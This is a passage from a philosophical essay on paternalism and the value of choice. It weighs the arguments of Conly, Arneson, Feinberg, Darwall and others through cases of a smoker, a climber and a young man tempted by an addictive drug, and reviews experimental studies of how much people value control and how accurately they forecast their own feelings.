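Conly can reply that her standard includes people's own priorities. A law that got most people's priorities wrong would frustrate more of their ends than it served, and so would fail her test. She argues that lawmakers can discover what people want about as well as they can do anything else, and that the criminal law already relies on notions as vague as harm and desert. This is a fair answer for the majority, but a ban applies one set of priorities to everybody, and those priorities really are alien to people like Ruth. Conly would count that against the ban, but Pugh sees a danger that she will overlook it if she has already classed these people as confused.

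Another philosopher, Nir Eyal, agrees with Conly that the state may sometimes interfere when people undercut their own chances of happiness, but he denies that this is the same as helping them live as they truly want. Many young people order the large fries because they don't much care about their health in old age. They have not chosen a poor means to their goals, because a healthy old age is not one of them. If Conly would still make the portion smaller for their sake, she seems to be serving their happiness rather than their goals.

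Conly could reply that a man of twenty will still have goals at sixty, and that clogged arteries will get in the way of them. That is true of almost everyone. But somebody must then decide how much his later goals should count against his present ones, and he might say that he already did so when he ordered the fries.

### The climber

Mara is thirty and climbs dangerous mountain faces in winter. If she carries on, she has a one in four chance of dying in about ten years' time. Otherwise she can expect to live another fifty. She has good friends and would like a long life, but not if it means giving up climbing, and she has thought about this carefully. A law now closes the faces to protect climbers from themselves. Is the law good for her?

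A hedonist would need to estimate how much pleasure Mara would get with and without the ban. Suppose her life contains 10 units of pleasure a year if she may climb and 8 if she may not. Under the ban she lives fifty years at 8 units, for a total of 400. Without it she has a three in four chance of living fifty years and a one in four chance of living ten, which averages forty years at 10 units, also 400. Whether the ban benefits her therefore depends on how well she would get on without climbing. If she took up sailing and reached 9 units a year, she would gain 50 units overall, but if she moped and sank to 7, she would lose 50.

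For a desire theorist, the sailing may not matter, because Mara wants to climb more than she wants to be as happy as possible. A ban that made her happier could still be bad for her. Arneson in 1989 would have asked whether her preference survived calm and informed reflection, and it seems to have. A life satisfaction survey would fit this approach quite well, since Plant (2025) argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that life satisfaction theories are a type of desire theory.

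Conly would find no mistake to correct in Mara's case, but might still favour the law if most other climbers underestimated the danger. Eyal's principle could support interfering with Mara herself if she would be happier sailing.

Arneson today would weigh the achievement and enjoyment of climbing against the years of love, friendship, knowledge and further achievement that the climber may lose. He can give extra weight to aims important to her, but her opinion does not determine the total. She also cannot argue that a short, glorious life has a better shape than a long one, because on Arneson's bare list the shape of a life adds no value. He might well conclude that climbing is bad for her. He would then have to ask whether it is bad enough to exceed her prerogative to do what is less than best for herself.

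The endorsement constraint gives Mara little protection if it applies to each good separately. She values her friends, so extra years with them would make her life better even by Dworkin's standard. Xian and Mao's veto does not help her either, because she has never rejected a long life. Kymlicka's wording protects her more, because the ban would make her live by someone else's ranking of safety and adventure.

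Suppose the ban goes ahead, and Mara lives to eighty. She has taught hundreds of children to climb on safe rock and has many friends, but she still thinks the legislature had no right to close the north face and wishes it hadn't. Arneson could say that the law gave her a better life than the one she wanted. Conly could say so only if the things Mara came to want and got mattered more to her than climbing the north face.

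## Is respect for choice a fetish?

Mara would probably say it doesn't matter whether the ban improved her life, because the decision to climb was hers. Arneson thinks people who argue like this misunderstand why choice is worth having. He writes that it is a mistake "to make a fetish of voluntary choice", a tool that works only sometimes and, like any tool, "should sometimes be tossed aside".

To make a fetish of something, in this sense, is to treat a means as if it were the end it serves. A miser does this with money. He starts saving so that he can eat well and keep warm, but he ends up cold and hungry because he won't spend his savings. According to the fetishism charge, people value choice because it tends to get them good lives, so someone who protects a choice that will predictably wreck a life makes the miser's mistake.

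Arneson supports the charge by comparing lucky people with unlucky ones. Suppose Joe takes the first job he sees advertised, because the office is near his bus stop, and marries a woman he has known for three weeks. The job suits him perfectly, and the marriage is happy for fifty years. Helen weighs every decision for months. She trains for a trade that machines might take over, puts her savings into a business that might fail, and buys a house by a river that floods about once a century. She knows each risk and rightly judges it to be small, but machines take over the trade, the business fails, and the river floods.

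Helen's choices score much higher than Joe's on Feinberg's scale of voluntariness, but Joe has the better life. On Arneson's view, Joe's aims are good because they would survive critical scrutiny, even though he never scrutinized them. If we defined a perfectly voluntary choice so strictly that it could never go against what is really valuable, hardly anyone would ever make one, and a soft paternalist who protected only such choices would no longer be defending people's right to run their own lives.

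Feinberg could accept all of this, because he never said that voluntary choices turn out well. Joe and Helen are a problem only for someone who thinks that choice matters because of its consequences. Some people would be richer if a prudent cousin managed their money, but few of us conclude that the cousin may take their chequebook, or that they make a fetish of property if they object.

Arneson counts autonomy among the things that make a life good, so he doesn't think choice is only a means to other goods. A fairer version of the charge is that someone makes a fetish of choice if she gives it more weight than its contribution to the chooser's life warrants, whether as a means or as a good in itself. Experiments can give some idea of how much people value deciding for themselves, but even when they value it highly, they may stand to lose more from a bad choice.

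### Is the ability to choose worth more than anything else?

Followers of Kant hold that rational agency, the ability to set ends, make plans and act for reasons, gives human beings their dignity and has a value that no benefit can match. Arneson sets out the argument against suicide that Kant drew from this view. Exchanging rational agency for mere benefits is always wrong, and a person who kills herself to escape pain makes this exchange, so suicide to escape pain is always wrong.

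Arneson asks us to imagine a patient who is dying slowly, in great pain that drugs cannot relieve. She is too ill to do anything significant for herself or anyone else, but she can still work on a few crossword puzzles each day. If rational agency had unsurpassable value, being able to do the crosswords would be worth months of agony. Arneson finds this incredible. He thinks rational agency is a bundle of abilities that come in degrees, and that we revere it largely for the chance it gives us to make something of our lives. As the abilities and the chance dwindle, so does its value. He puts that value at "some large but finite" amount even in a healthy and fortunate person.

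This argument is convincing against Kant, but it does little to undermine Feinberg, who also rejected Kant's view. Arneson credits him with seeing that it is wrong to make a fetish of rational agency. The patient with the crosswords wants to die, so letting her do so both respects her choice and spares her pain. The example would help Arneson more if respecting her choice and sparing her pain required different actions.

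Antipaternalists should not want to give infinite value to the ability to choose. If it were worth more than everything else, we would have an overwhelming reason to stop people from destroying it through suicide or drugs. To protect a person's ability to choose, we have to refuse to let her use it up as she likes. Dean (2021), in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, argues that theories which base our duties on respect for a capacity owe much of their appeal to subtle ambiguities and confusions. We can easily slide from admiring people's ability to choose to thinking that we should let them do what they have chosen.

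### One choice now or five later

Philosophers describe this difference as one between honoring a value in one's own acts and promoting it as much as possible, a distinction Gerald Dworkin used against Conly. Philip Pettit illustrates it with two kinds of pacifist in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000). One never takes part in violence. The other wants as little violence as possible, and would fight a war if it were likely to prevent worse ones. The Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second. Consequentialists hold that we should promote values, even when this means failing to honor them.

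Suppose Ruth's nephew Leo, who is twenty-two, has decided to try a highly addictive drug. He has read about it, he is calm, and nobody is pressuring him. Ruth finds the packet and could flush it away. Over the next ten years Leo will have to decide what work to do, where to live, whom to live with, whether to have children and how to use his savings. If he becomes addicted, his craving will in effect settle all five questions. If Ruth wants him to make as many of his own important decisions as possible, she will flush the drug away to protect those later decisions. If she honors his choices, she will leave the packet where it is, though she may argue with him if he is willing to listen.

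Leo might not become addicted. If the probability that he does is *p*, then leaving him alone gives him this choice and, on average, 5(1 − *p*) of the later ones. Blocking him gives him all five later choices but not this one. Blocking therefore preserves more choices whenever *p* is greater than one in five. This treats all the choices as equally important. If trying the drug mattered only a tenth as much to Leo as each of the others, then any risk above one in fifty would be enough.

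Arneson thinks a society could forbid methamphetamine without seeming unduly restrictive to most of us, because the drug offers so little compared with the misery it causes. Leo's example gives a reason for such a ban that doesn't depend on misery or health. Even someone who made a fetish of choice, valuing nothing else, could therefore be a hard paternalist and flush the packet away.

Honoring choices can also occasionally require interference. Pettit notes that we can ask a person to comply with a value at every moment or over her life as a whole. Suppose Ruth knows that if Leo becomes addicted, she will lock him in the spare room five times. If she flushes the drug away now, she will interfere with him only once over her life as a whole. But if only Leo's craving, not Ruth, would control his later decisions, she cannot justify flushing the drug this way, because she would not interfere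 with him by leaving him alone.

Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the seller gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act, and the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free not to be free. This could be read as promoting freedom by weighing one choice against many, but then Mill should also have wanted Ruth to flush the packet away. He proposed only that the contract be void. A man could still work for a master without pay for as long as he liked, and the law would merely refuse to force him back when he changed his mind. One can therefore honor everything he chooses to do, including leaving, without enforcing the sale. Leo's case is harder, since no court can void an addiction. Feinberg is more permissive than Mill, because he thinks a person's sovereignty includes the right to give it up.

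### Is it irrational not to promote what one values?

If Ruth thinks it is so important for Leo to run his own life, it can seem irrational for her not to flush the packet away. The thought behind this, as Nye, Plunkett and Ku (2015) describe it in *Non-Consequentialism Demystified*, is that there seems to be an inexorable connection between thinking a state of affairs is good and thinking we have reason to bring it about.

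The political philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar puzzle about rights. He thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of getting people's rights respected. He contrasted this view with that of a "utilitarian of rights" (Pettit's term), who would have the state violate a few rights if this prevented more violations overall. It is odd to care so much about a right yet refuse to violate it once to prevent five violations. Nozick answered that people have separate lives, and that someone who sacrifices one person to protect others is using him for their benefit.

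This answer does not help with Leo, because his later choices are his own and Ruth would not be sacrificing him for anyone else. So antipaternalists cannot borrow the usual explanation of why it is wrong to kill one person to save five. They need another reason why Leo's present choice should prevail over his later ones.

Pettit makes the puzzle harder. If I think it is right for me to leave other people's choices alone, then I must think it right for anyone else in my position, since it can't matter that I am me. So I have reason to want everyone to leave other people's choices alone. But suppose I could get five people to stop interfering by interfering once myself. If I refuse, I seem to be treating my own conduct as special. Pettit thinks I can avoid this only by holding that what is right is relative to the person acting. I would then be like a patriot, who can understand why foreigners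 love their countries without sharing any goal with them. He considers this a substantial drawback, though he does not say that it rules the view out.

People who take promises seriously may not find this so hard to accept. If I have promised to meet a friend, I have a reason to turn up that strangers do not have, and nobody expects me to stand her up so that two strangers can keep their appointments. Pettit's argument also gives Ruth no reason to flush the packet away. It implies at most that she should want people to interfere with each other as little as possible, and nobody interferes with Leo unless she takes the packet. The craving may ruin his life, but it does not involve anyone failing to respect him. Only someone who wants to maximize free choice, rather than minimize interference, has a reason to take the drug away.

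If Ruth leaves the packet where it is, she is probably thinking about Leo and not about her own moral record, which a consequentialist might still suspect is her main concern.

### Who has the authority to decide?

Darwall's account would explain this. In his example, the middle-aged daughter whose parents urge her to eat her broccoli can answer them in two ways. She can try to persuade them that she would be better off choosing her own food. If they believe her, they have a reason to let her choose, but it is the same reason anyone else would have to bring this about. Or she can tell them to back off. She has the authority to demand this, and they owe her an apology if they ignore her demand.

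On Darwall's view, such a reason exists only because one person can address it to another. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, lists what Darwall thinks this requires. Both people must have authority to make claims on each other, be able to respond to such claims, and be answerable if they don't. So the parents go wrong by treating something their daughter is entitled to decide as a problem about her welfare.

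The authority she claims also differs from the value of not being interfered with. Darwall imagines a case in which the sight of you interfering with A would shock B into leaving C alone. If interference is simply a bad thing, it makes no difference whether you go ahead, because there will be one interference either way. But A can still demand that you leave him alone, and telling him that C will be spared doesn't answer that demand.

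If Darwall is right, the fetishism charge fails. The miser has forgotten that money is a means, but the daughter need not think of choosing her own vegetables as a means to anything. We treat other kinds of authority in the same way. Players who accept a referee's decision on a penalty do not make a fetish of his judgment, even though a spectator may see clearly that he is wrong.

A welfarist could reply that referees have authority because matches go better with them, and that leagues drop referees who keep blundering. The welfarist could then ask why a person's authority over her own life shouldn't also depend on how well she uses it. Darwall would answer that we cannot make any claims on one another without supposing that free and rational people have the authority to make them. When Ruth's sister demands that Ruth take better care of herself, she treats Ruth as someone who can respond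 to demands and make them in return.

This seems right, but it gives Ruth only some authority, not necessarily authority over everything that mainly affects her. Leo could have the standing to demand honesty and fair treatment from his aunt without having the standing to demand that she let him become an addict. Darwall says that people may demand to make their own choices "within certain limits", and that a valid demand creates a reason, whatever its weight. So his account explains well what kind of wrong paternalism is, but it does not settle how often paternalism is wrong, or whether preventing a great harm could justify it.

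### Does protection from interference give people a higher status?

Another reply is that protection from interference expresses a person's status. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm have defended rights in roughly this way. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent two other killings, then each of us would be someone whom others may kill for that purpose, and saving the two would not change this. Similarly, if Leo's aunt Ruth may override him whenever doing so preserves more of his choices, he might make more decisions over his lifetime, but he would need her permission for each of them and would never have the final say.

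This would explain why careless and unlucky people have as strong a claim to decide for themselves as anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, philosophers interpret basic autonomy broadly enough to include most adults, because they connect it with equal political standing and with moral and legal responsibility. On this view, autonomous people deserve respect for their ability to decide, and this respect is a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Joe never thinks before he acts, but he still deserves this respect if he meets the minimum for basic autonomy. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, argues that coercion can offend the dignity of competent people even when it stops them from acting irrationally and harming themselves.

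In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling challenge Nagel's and Kamm's attempts to derive such protections from the value of having them. They prefer to say that what is right does not depend on what is good. There is a difficulty in arguing that we have a status because it would be good to have, since immortality would also be good to have and we don't have it.

It is also not obvious that a person has a higher status if others must leave her alone. Someone whom others must not allow to drown also matters a great deal, and in ten years Leo might feel that his aunt had not treated him as if he mattered. Adults who vote for a seat belt law do not seem to reduce themselves to the status of children, at least if they can all vote to repeal it. The reply from status is more convincing when one person quietly takes charge of another, as Ruth would if she got rid of the drug while Leo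 was out.

### Can one promote respect for choice?

Chappell thinks that respect for autonomy is no reason to reject consequentialism. In *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*, he argues that a consequentialist can try to let people have what they want for their own lives, instead of trying to make their lives go as well as possible. She can defer to their preferences rather than to her favourite theory of welfare, and even defer to plainly imprudent choices, such as putting a weak present preference ahead of a strong future one.

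Chappell would ignore what busybodies want for other people. He imagines a young man who wants to leave a traditional community, perhaps Amish, while everyone else in it dearly wants him to stay. However many of them there are, the young man's wish settles which outcome is better in itself. The others' preferences would count only if they were about their own lives. If a curse would kill them all when he left, he might have to stay, because they don't want to die.

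A consequentialist like this would let Ruth smoke on her balcony. She might leave Leo alone too, if she gave priority to his present preference. So promoting autonomy requires blocking the drug if autonomy means making as many important choices as possible, but not if it means getting what one now wants for one's own life.

Chappell's view is harder to accept when one person's autonomy conflicts with other people's. Suppose the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Chappell says pushing him maximizes autonomy, because five people then get the future they want instead of one. People tend to say we must defer to the man about what happens to his body, but they don't think of deferring to the five about theirs. Chappell still supports rules against using people's bodies without permission, but on the grounds that such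 rules have good effects, not that autonomy itself requires them.

Ruth would therefore be safe only as long as nobody could do more good by interfering with her. If publicly confiscating Ruth's cigarettes would embarrass five other families into leaving their smokers alone, Chappell's argument would favour her sister doing it, other things being equal. Ruth might wish the other smokers well and still object that the cigarettes are hers. On Darwall's view, that objection would be good on its own, but on Chappell's it would need support from the wider benefits of letting people keep what is theirs.

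Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that doing what someone wants because they want it can still be paternalistic. For example, Ruth's sister might weigh the reasons for and against taking the cigarettes, count Ruth's wishes as one strong reason against, and find that they just tip the balance. She then leaves the cigarettes alone because of what Ruth wants. But she has still treated the decision as hers to make, and Ruth might be annoyed to learn how close it was.

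Some defenders of respect accept a degree of weighing. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that we should respect both what people choose and what they prefer on the whole, which often differ. He thinks it may be right to frustrate one fairly unimportant preference to satisfy several important ones, even if this means interfering with one person to support another. If Leo reached for the drug although he would much prefer, on the whole, to avoid addiction, respect for him would give Ruth a reason to stop him and a reason to let him take it.

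Grill also explains why choices should count even when they don't match a person's preferences. He thinks we are partly our acting selves, so what we do belongs to us even when we do it by mistake. Someone who breaks a badly placed vase may not be to blame, but perhaps should still pick up the pieces. On this view, Helen's disasters are her own in a way they would not have been if a guardian had decided for her. That is a reason to value choice regardless of how it turns out, but it seems a fairly weak one, since Helen might gladly have let the guardian choose the house.

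### Can someone make a fetish of welfare?

An antipaternalist can make the same charge against the welfarist. Arneson quotes the philosopher David Velleman, who writes that the value of a person's good is "only a shadow" of the value of the person herself. We want Ruth to be healthy because Ruth matters. If her sister protects Ruth's health by overriding Ruth's choice, the sister seems to care more about Ruth's health than about Ruth.

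People can also reasonably care about things other than their own welfare. Darwall mentions environmentalists who work tirelessly for results that may come only after they are dead. Suppose one of them is exhausting herself, and her friends could sabotage her campaign to save a forest and make her take a long holiday. She might be much better off if they did. But she cares more about the forest than about her own comfort, and it is hard to see why her friends should put her comfort first when she does not. As Wall notes in *Autonomy and Options*, people widely take the same view of patients who refuse life-sustaining treatment.

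Arneson can accommodate the environmentalist. He distinguishes virtuous imprudence, in which a person reasonably sacrifices her own interests to benefit others, from vicious imprudence, which brings nobody else any compensating benefit. He thinks a sensible paternalist would target only the vicious kind. Velleman's argument also offers doubtful support for a defense of choice, since he was defending Kant's opposition to suicide. If what matters is a value in the person that she must live up to, that value may count against her choices as well as her comfort.

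Welfare is not much like the miser's money, either. Friendship and freedom from pain are not means to something else. Although we want Ruth's life to go well because we care about her, it would be strange to say we cared about her but didn't mind whether she suffered. So a welfarist does not make a fetish of welfare merely by giving it great weight.

A welfarist may be guilty of fetishism if she mistakes a measure of welfare for welfare itself. A health minister who wanted people to live as long as possible, however little they enjoyed it, would be much like a miser. The charge of fetishism also has some force against Conly, whose test would permit overriding someone's choice for even the slightest net gain. It has less force against Arneson, who lets people do what is less than best for themselves.

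The welfarist's reply also depends on her theory of welfare. Arneson admits that if a person's good is only the satisfaction of her desires, perhaps her good is "not such a big deal morally speaking", and it becomes more plausible that her rights should always come first. He thinks overriding her choices makes better sense if we can turn her from a grim life towards one that is genuinely good for her. A welfarist who relies on an objective list therefore has a better answer to the charge, though she needs to be right about what belongs on the list.

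Both sides can claim to respect people. In 1984 the philosopher Peter Railton wrote, in a passage reproduced in *quotes consequentialism deontology*, that he doubted whether appeals to respect could settle the dispute. One side thinks respect means not using people in certain ways, and the other thinks it means giving each person's good an equal claim on us. Eggleston, in *Consequentialism and Respect*, describes a strategy for defending utilitarianism that starts from treating individuals respectfully. So a welfarist could say that she wants to stop Leo because she respects him, and Leo could reply that she doesn't.

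### Who is making a fetish of choice?

Someone makes a fetish of choice only if she values it more than her own reasons justify. Mill is open to the charge, because he defended liberty by its good effects and yet opposed paternalism without exception. He needs to show that allowing exceptions would do more harm than good in the long run. If he can't, he is protecting some choices for no reason he accepts. The charge also applies to anyone who thinks the ability to choose has infinite value because of what it lets us achieve, since some people can achieve very little with it.

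Feinberg is vulnerable to the charge of fetishism where he lets everything depend on whether a choice is just voluntary enough. But when he says that Ruth's life belongs to her, he is not overvaluing a tool. Arneson disagrees with him about whether she has such a right, or at least whether it is absolute. Arneson's examples of seat belts and the disappointed young man are good reasons to doubt that it is absolute, but they don't depend on the charge of fetishism.

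The same is true of Darwall's view and of the reply from status. A welfarist may deny that people have so much authority over their own lives, but she cannot refute the view that they do by showing that choices often turn out badly. If Ruth says she should be free to smoke because she knows what is best for her, her sister can answer with evidence about Ruth's health and happiness. If Ruth says instead that the decision is hers, her sister has to argue that Ruth's authority does not extend that far, or that enough is at stake to override it.

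## How much is choosing worth to the person who chooses?

A ban on cigarettes would probably lengthen Ruth's life. It would also take away the pleasure of smoking and the choice whether to smoke. Arneson agrees that losing the choice is a loss, since he counts autonomy as an important part of a good life, but he thinks autonomy's value is finite. To decide whether he gives it too little weight or his opponents give it too much, we need some idea of how large the loss is.

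### Why people want to choose

The simplest reason to want a choice is that one expects a better result from choosing. Ruth knows which brand she likes, and a stranger would have to guess. But this reason holds only while she is the better judge. Walker (2022), in *Value of choice*, points out that a patient has grounds to let her doctor decide if she thinks the doctor knows better what will serve her ends and has her interests at heart.

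Choosing may also be part of a good life in itself. Wall imagines someone who never chooses but is given whatever she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it. He thinks that even if she is perfectly satisfied, her life lacks something because she has no control over it. Choosing matters in another way when two good lives cannot be ranked, perhaps a life in medicine and a life in music. Someone who chooses between them gives her life its own pattern, and nobody else could have chosen better for her.

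Wall treats autonomy as one good among several, and thinks people achieve it over a whole life, or a long stretch of one, rather than in single decisions. If he is right, a woman who has chosen her own work, husband and home loses very little autonomy when a law makes her wear a seat belt. His view also implies that we cannot work out what autonomy is worth to her by valuing each of her choices separately and adding up the values.

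The philosopher T. M. Scanlon notes that we sometimes want a result to come from us. Ruth might want to pick her sister's birthday present herself, even if a shop assistant has better taste, because the present is supposed to reflect what Ruth thinks and feels. Scanlon calls this the representative value of choice.

He also gives choice a symbolic value, which is the subject of Walker's paper. Denying someone a choice that other people would get can mark her as less competent or less important than they are. Walker thinks that if hospitals generally let patients go home when staying would be safer, they should let older patients with declining capacities go home too. This value comes from having the opportunity to choose, whether or not one takes it. A patient who doesn't care which of two very similar antibiotics she gets might tell the doctor to decide, but still mind if the doctor never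 asked.

Symbolic value depends heavily on who else keeps the choice, which is another reason a ban that covers everyone is less demeaning than one that singles people out. But a welfarist cannot accept all of Scanlon's point. Walker thinks a doctor who demeans a patient wrongs her, while a welfarist can count the slight only to the extent that it makes her life worse.

### What people pay to stay in control

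To measure what choosing is worth apart from its results, an experimenter has to hold the results fixed. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) did this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants first stated the terms on which they would just be willing to hand a decision over to someone else. On those terms, keeping the decision and handing it over each amounted to a gamble. Participants later priced the same two gambles with no decision attached. Most valued the gamble from handing over the decision more highly, so they must have been demanding extra money to give up the decision itself.

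In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) briefly showed participants some logic puzzles that they would have to solve later and others that a partner would have to solve. Participants estimated the chance that each puzzle would be solved correctly, then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they solved one of their own puzzles and a bet that paid $20 if their partner solved one of his. Someone who thinks she has a 50 percent chance and her partner has a 56 percent chance, but still bets on herself, gives up $1.20 of expected winnings.

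If the participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the decisions, given their own estimates of their chances. They actually did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of her expected earnings from the bets. Overconfidence cannot explain this, because the comparison is already based on those estimates.

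The premium varied a good deal from person to person. The experiment had 108 participants, most of them probably students. In a 2012 working paper on it, Owens and colleagues estimated the average premium at between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on the method. The most common premium was zero, and some participants paid to bet on their partner instead. Hardly anyone bet on themselves when their partner's chances were more than 20 percentage points better, which meant that doing so cost over $4.

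The quiz does not quite measure the value of choosing, however, because a participant who bets on her partner has also made a choice. She gives up having her earnings depend on her own performance, which she may want because she enjoys or takes pride in solving puzzles. The experiment by Bartling, Fehr and Herz comes closer to measuring the value of making a decision, but the decision also affected another participant's earnings, so some people may have been paying for power over someone else.

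### From a $20 bet to a life

These percentages may not hold for larger decisions, but suppose they did. If Ruth invested her own savings, she would have $200,000 for her retirement, and if a prudent cousin invested them for her, she would have $260,000. At 15 percent of the larger sum, control would be worth $39,000 to her. That is less than the $60,000 she would lose by keeping it, so she would do better to let the cousin invest her savings.

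The calculation is unreliable. The prize in the quiz was always $20, so we can't tell from the results whether the premium would grow in proportion to the stakes, grow faster, or stay at about a dollar. The kind of decision probably matters as much as the sum. Few people think that a logic puzzle expresses who they are, but many would turn down a spouse chosen by an expert, even if they expected to be much less happy with their own choice. Ruth might happily let her cousin manage her savings but refuse to let him choose her friends.

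The price a person will pay for control also measures how much she wants it, which may differ from how much good it does her. Owens and colleagues say that money lost through mistaken beliefs is easy to count as a loss of welfare, but that it is less clear how to regard money paid for control. A desire theorist could say that the participants bought something they wanted. Arneson, who thinks people can be wrong about what is good for them, could say that some of them overpaid.

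The experiments count against two extreme views. Some participants knowingly gave up expected money to keep control, so people do not want it only as a means to better results. Nor did anyone whose individual quiz choices Owens and colleagues analysed insist on control whatever it cost. All but one bet on their partner at least once, and the exception had always rated his own chances higher. These results fit Arneson's view that the value of choosing is finite, though no $20 bet could refute someone who thinks a few choices in life are beyond price.

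### When people take choices away from others

A legislator who bans cigarettes has to judge what Ruth's choice is worth to her. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels 2021) studied how people make such judgments. Participants called Choice Architects decided which of three options would be available to a stranger. Each option paid some money at once and some half a year later, and taking more at once meant getting less overall.

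When one option paid nothing at once and 15 units of money later, about 15 percent of the Choice Architects withheld the option of getting 2 at once and 9 later, and 31 percent withheld the option of getting 4 at once and 2 later. They could have advised the strangers instead, by writing them a message or marking an option as inadvisable. Withholding an option also didn't spare the strangers any temptation, because they ranked all three options without knowing which ones they could have.

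The Choice Architects mostly believed they were helping. But Ambuehl and colleagues found that the more patient ones imposed more patience on others, and that they all tended to assume, wrongly, that strangers would choose much as they would. The same pattern appeared in their views on real policies, where people who drank less gave more support to raising alcohol taxes in another country. If Ruth's sister has never wanted a cigarette, she may easily conclude that Ruth would lose little by quitting.

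Conly could take some comfort from another result. The Choice Architects imposed much more patience on strangers who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than on those who were content to be impatient. So people pay some attention to what others want for themselves, at least when told. But a legislature seldom has this information about each smoker, and could not use it in a ban that covers everyone.

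In a larger study, *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) tested how far people will go to intervene when they know what the other person wants. They ran two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Someone was about to choose between a certain $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. Participants learned that she was mistaken about the odds and would otherwise have preferred the $4. About 85 percent of those who could correct her mistake did so. Of those who could only remove the gamble or leave her alone, about a third removed it. It made little difference whether she had miscalculated the odds or received false information.

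Some of those who left her alone may have thought the gamble was better for her, since it pays $5 on average. In the second experiment, some participants therefore had to choose for her between the $4 and the gamble. About 70 percent gave her the $4. From this, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of Americans would promote her welfare as she sees it, but not by restricting her choice. They classify another 53 percent as welfarists.

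Feinberg could agree with the 34 percent, since a mistake that costs a few dollars is more like buying a dull novel than swallowing poison. Some of these people might well change their minds if the woman were about to bet her house.

### Does individuality need practice?

Mill thought choosing benefits people by exercising their abilities, which no single choice could reveal. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, reason, look ahead, gather what he needs for a decision, and stick to it firmly. He exercises these abilities only to the extent that he runs his life by his own judgment. Someone who lets the world choose for him needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". Mill feared that such people would end up with no strong wishes of their own, and that society would lose the originality on which progress depends.

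Conly grants that people need practice at choosing. A passenger in the back seat does not learn the route, and someone who has only played poker for plastic chips will not know what to do in Las Vegas. But she thinks Mill was wrong to expect people to become individuals if the law leaves them alone, because they conform anyway. In experiments by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people estimated how far a light seemed to move in a dark room. Their estimates drew closer together when they gave them in a group, and they tended to keep to the group's range when they were alone again.

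Mill could welcome this evidence, since he complained at length that people imitate one another. If people conform this much without any laws, the few who resist may need more protection. Conly admits that paternalistic laws will frustrate some of them. Her example is the daredevil Evel Knievel, who might never have had his career if a sensible legislator had forbidden people to jump canyons on motorcycles. She replies that all laws are general, and that a good law may still do harm in particular cases.

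She also argues that governments can encourage individuality. Her examples are compulsory schooling and the 1967 American court ruling that protected interracial marriage when most people still disapproved of it. Schooling is a fair example, although Mill approved of making it compulsory. The marriage ruling supports Mill, because it gave people more freedom to choose without forcing anyone to choose well.

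Conly's other suggestion comes from Aristotle, who thought people learn to act well by being made to do so until it becomes a habit. She recalls that Americans used to throw rubbish out of their cars, and that laws against littering changed their behavior and eventually their attitudes. But a habit of not littering is different from skill in making decisions. A man who has never been able to buy cigarettes may have healthy habits but no practice in resisting temptation.

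Her best reply is that she would leave most decisions to the individual. A ban on cigarettes would still let Ruth choose her work, her friends, what to read and where to live, which is plenty of practice at choosing. Mill's argument is therefore much stronger against a government that regulates everything than against any particular law.

### When losing a choice is a relief

Conly adds that people are often glad to be rid of a choice. She hates comparing pensions, mortgages and health insurance, and she doesn't want to draw up safety standards for her own car. She does want to choose the colour of her dining room, though she would readily agree that her car's safety matters more. So the importance of a decision can be a poor guide to how much a person values making it herself.

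This counts against the assumption that the gravest choices are always the ones people most want to keep, but it is less clear that it supports a ban. Conly could have handed the pension to an adviser and kept the right to overrule him, just as a patient can ask her doctor to choose. A smoker who wants to quit is in a harder position because she cannot hand over her cravings in the same way. Wall points out that an enticing option can draw people away from the lives they mean to lead, so they may have more control over their lives without it. A ban might be a relief for a smoker who spends every evening trying not to go out for another pack. It would not bring that relief to Ruth, who spends her evenings on the balcony and has no such struggle.

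## How well do people predict what will make their own lives go well?

Ruth expects to be less happy without her cigarettes, but she may be wrong. If she is, a ban would take less from her than she thinks. Arneson and Conly need such mistakes to be common, because they hold that people's choices often harm them in ways somebody could have foreseen.

Not every mistaken prediction supports the welfarists' case. Evidence that people mispredict how their choices will turn out doesn't show that they choose worse than they could. A woman choosing between two jobs may expect too much of both and still take the one that suits her better. Even evidence that people choose worse than they could doesn't show that someone else would choose better for them. The woman may take the worse job and still do better than if her sister had chosen for her.

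### Predicting feelings

Psychologists call predicting one's own future feelings affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, distinguish four things a person might predict: whether she will feel good or bad, which emotions she will have, how strong they will be, and how long they will last. People predict very well whether an event will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's research review, *Affective forecasting* (2025).

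When people mispredict their feelings, they usually expect an event to affect them more than it does, which psychologists call the impact bias. One cause is that they focus on the event and forget everything else that will be going on. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives the example of someone who imagines winning the lottery and thinks of her new freedom, but overlooks the tax bill and the cousins asking for money. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness. The error shrank when the fans first thought about what else would be on their minds after the game. People also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things.

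Ruth may well make this error about giving up smoking. She pictures the balcony without a cigarette and leaves out the rest of the evening. But she would make the same error about lung disease and overestimate how miserable it would make her, giving her more reason to quit than the facts warrant. So the fact that people exaggerate doesn't show whether Ruth smokes too much or too little for her own happiness.

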